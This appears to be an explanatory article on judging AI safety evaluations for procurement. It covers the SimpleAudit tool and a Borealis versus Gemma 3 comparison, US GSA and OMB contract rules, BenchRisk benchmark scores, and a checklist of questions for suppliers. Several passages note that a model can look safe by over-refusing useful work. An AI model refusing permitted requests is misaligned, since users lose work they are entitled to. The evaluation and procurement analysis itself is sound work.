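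To choose between shortlisted models, a buyer should test them in its own setting if it can. Gautam and colleagues built a free tool for this, SimpleAudit. One language model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the candidate model over several turns. Another, the judge, grades the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. SimpleAudit converts the average grade to a score out of 100 and separately reports the critical rate, the share of conversations graded 0. All the models can run on the buyer's own computers, so confidential prompts don't have to leave the organisation.

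The researchers first checked that the tool could detect a known difference by comparing ordinary models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model had an 89% to 100% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen run of its altered version. The model under test also explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did.

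They then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, as a Norwegian public agency might. The test had 36 scenarios in Norwegian covering healthcare, safety, language and the public sector, and they ran each one ten times. Gemma's scores in the table were calculated from the published differences. The last two columns show Borealis's critical rate minus Gemma's, in percentage points.

| Size (parameters) | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Critical rate, all scenarios | Critical rate, language scenarios |
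|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 3.8 | −2.5 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 13.7 | −23.9 | Not higher |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | 35.3 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | 37.7 | −7.5 | +3.8 |

Borealis had the higher score and the lower critical rate at every size, although the smallest models' scores were too close to tell apart. But on the language scenarios, the two families scored about the same, and Borealis had severe failures more often at three of the four sizes. Gautam and colleagues conclude that which model is safer depends on the category and on the measure of risk.

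The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the differences could easily be chance. Differences of 3.8 and 2.5 points match 3 and 2 conversations out of 80, the total that eight language scenarios run ten times each would give. An agency that cares most about language should read those few conversations and test more scenarios before basing its decision on these differences.

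Local testing can also go wrong in ways that an inexperienced buyer might not notice. In an earlier check with eight scenarios, a single run of an ordinary model typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run average. The two families differed by only 6 or 7 points at the larger sizes, so a buyer who ran the test once could have picked the wrong one. The smallest judge gave mild or passing grades to 44% of the serious failures that a much stronger judge had identified. The strongest auditor drove even the ordinary models to such low scores that the differences between them nearly disappeared.

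### Approving a use and noticing deterioration

The largest Borealis model scored highest in the Norwegian comparison, but it passed only 21.7% of its conversations and failed 15.3% at the most severe grade. An agency could reasonably prefer it to Gemma and still decide that neither should advise the public. Gautam and colleagues say their results are for experts to review and don't clear any model for deployment.

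Before approving a model, a company has to estimate the harm that the finished product would still cause and judge whether the benefits justify it. In the payments example, Model A's mistakes cost about 1.12 per task. If the agent saves the company less than that, the company shouldn't use it, even though Model B is much worse. An average isn't enough for a company that couldn't survive a single large loss. With 100 attacks and a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one successful attack is 87%.

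After the purchase, the buyer needs to know whether an update has made the product worse. The buyer can use an imperfect test for this, as long as it stays the same and is large enough. The test would need about 1,100 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Missing that rise would cost the payments company another 10,000 per 10,000 tasks. The buyer also needs warning of updates and a period when both versions are available, which only the supplier can provide.

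### What procurement rules ask for

The US government has started to write some of these needs into its contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies what to request when they buy a language model. The list includes the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum mentions benchmark scores only as something a card often contains.

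An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of bias tests, the system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and any changes made by a reseller. The memorandum sets no pass mark and doesn't call for an overall score. It concerns truthfulness and political neutrality, which is a narrower subject than safety. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. DOE (2026) tells US Department of Energy staff to apply the requirements at every stage, from planning a purchase to closing out the contract.

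The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, went further in a draft contract clause published in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Contractors would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version alongside the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. They would also have had seven days to report any change that weakened the safeguards.

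The same draft would have prohibited a system from refusing government requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. A high refusal rate could therefore have breached the contract, even though it would have improved the system's safety ranking.

GSA changed the clause after criticism from industry and issued the final version in September. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October and requires contractors to report security incidents affecting government data within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It also covers notice of changes to the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause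 uses the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST to identify which subcontractors' work is covered, not to set a score.

The final clause is narrower than the drafts in some ways. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* notes that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data directly. A small private buyer may not be able to negotiate similar rights, but it can still rerun its own tests after each update.

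Raconteur reports that AISI's findings don't bind buyers in the UK, and it advises firms in regulated industries to do their own stress tests and red-teaming instead of relying on trusted vendors. That is sensible advice for a bank, but a school would still need someone else's results.

### Judging the benchmark itself

A buyer who relies on someone else's results can at least ask how likely the benchmark is to mislead. BenchRisk, the register of benchmark failures that grew out of work on AILuminate, now scores benchmarks on that risk. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers multiply each failure's severity by its likelihood, and the benchmark earns points for measures that reduce either one.

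For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns the difference of 0.56 points. BenchRisk converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a user is less likely to draw a wrong conclusion.

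| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |

BenchRisk's mean is also a single number, and it can hide the score that matters most to a buyer. BBQ's mean of 49 is one of the higher ones among the 26 benchmarks, but its longevity score is 0. Longevity measures whether results stay trustworthy over time, for instance after developers could have trained on the prompts. That score matters to a buyer who wants to track a product through several updates. For a buyer deciding whether to approve a new use, comprehensiveness matters most, and even AILuminate scores only 51 on it.

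BenchRisk's scores depend heavily on expert judgment. When five reviewers separately scored BBQ, their agreement was only moderate. AILuminate has the highest mean score, but it shares an author with BenchRisk. BenchRisk's maintainers also don't plan to require evidence for what benchmark publishers say about their own practices. There is no good evidence yet that buyers who follow the scores make better decisions. The lists of failures and remedies may be more useful than the scores, because a buyer can turn them into questions for a supplier.

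### What to ask for beside a figure

Gautam and colleagues propose a minimum set of facts to publish with any comparative safety score, including the test's configuration, the judge, the uncertainty and the claims the score doesn't support. The table extends their list to other kinds of figures. Few suppliers will provide everything in the table. A small buyer should insist at least on the exact product tested and the over-refusal rate, since a supplier that has tested its product properly should have both.

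| Ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date, system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning setting | The figure may describe a different product from the one on sale |
| Who ran the test, who paid for it and what they sell | A tester may profit from an alarming result, and a developer from a reassuring one |
| Where the prompts came from, and in which languages | They may not resemble what the buyer's users will send |
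| What counts as a success or failure, and how many attempts the attacker had | Two firms can use the same name for different rates |
| How the evaluator counted broken runs and ungraded responses | Counting them as safe flatters an unreliable model |
| The judge, and its error rates on this model's responses | When failures are rare, most of those reported may be mistakes |
| The over-refusal rate on harmless requests like the buyer's own | A model can look safe by refusing useful work |
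| Results for each hazard, with the number of severe failures | An average can hide the one failure that matters to this buyer |
| The formula, the weights and any reference model | The buyer may need different weights, and the reference may have changed |
| The number of separate scenarios, and the margin of error | Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't make them representative |
| The previous version's result on the same test | Without it, the buyer can't tell whether an update made things worse |
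| What the test left out, such as adaptive attacks or agents with tools | A pass says nothing about risks that nobody tested |
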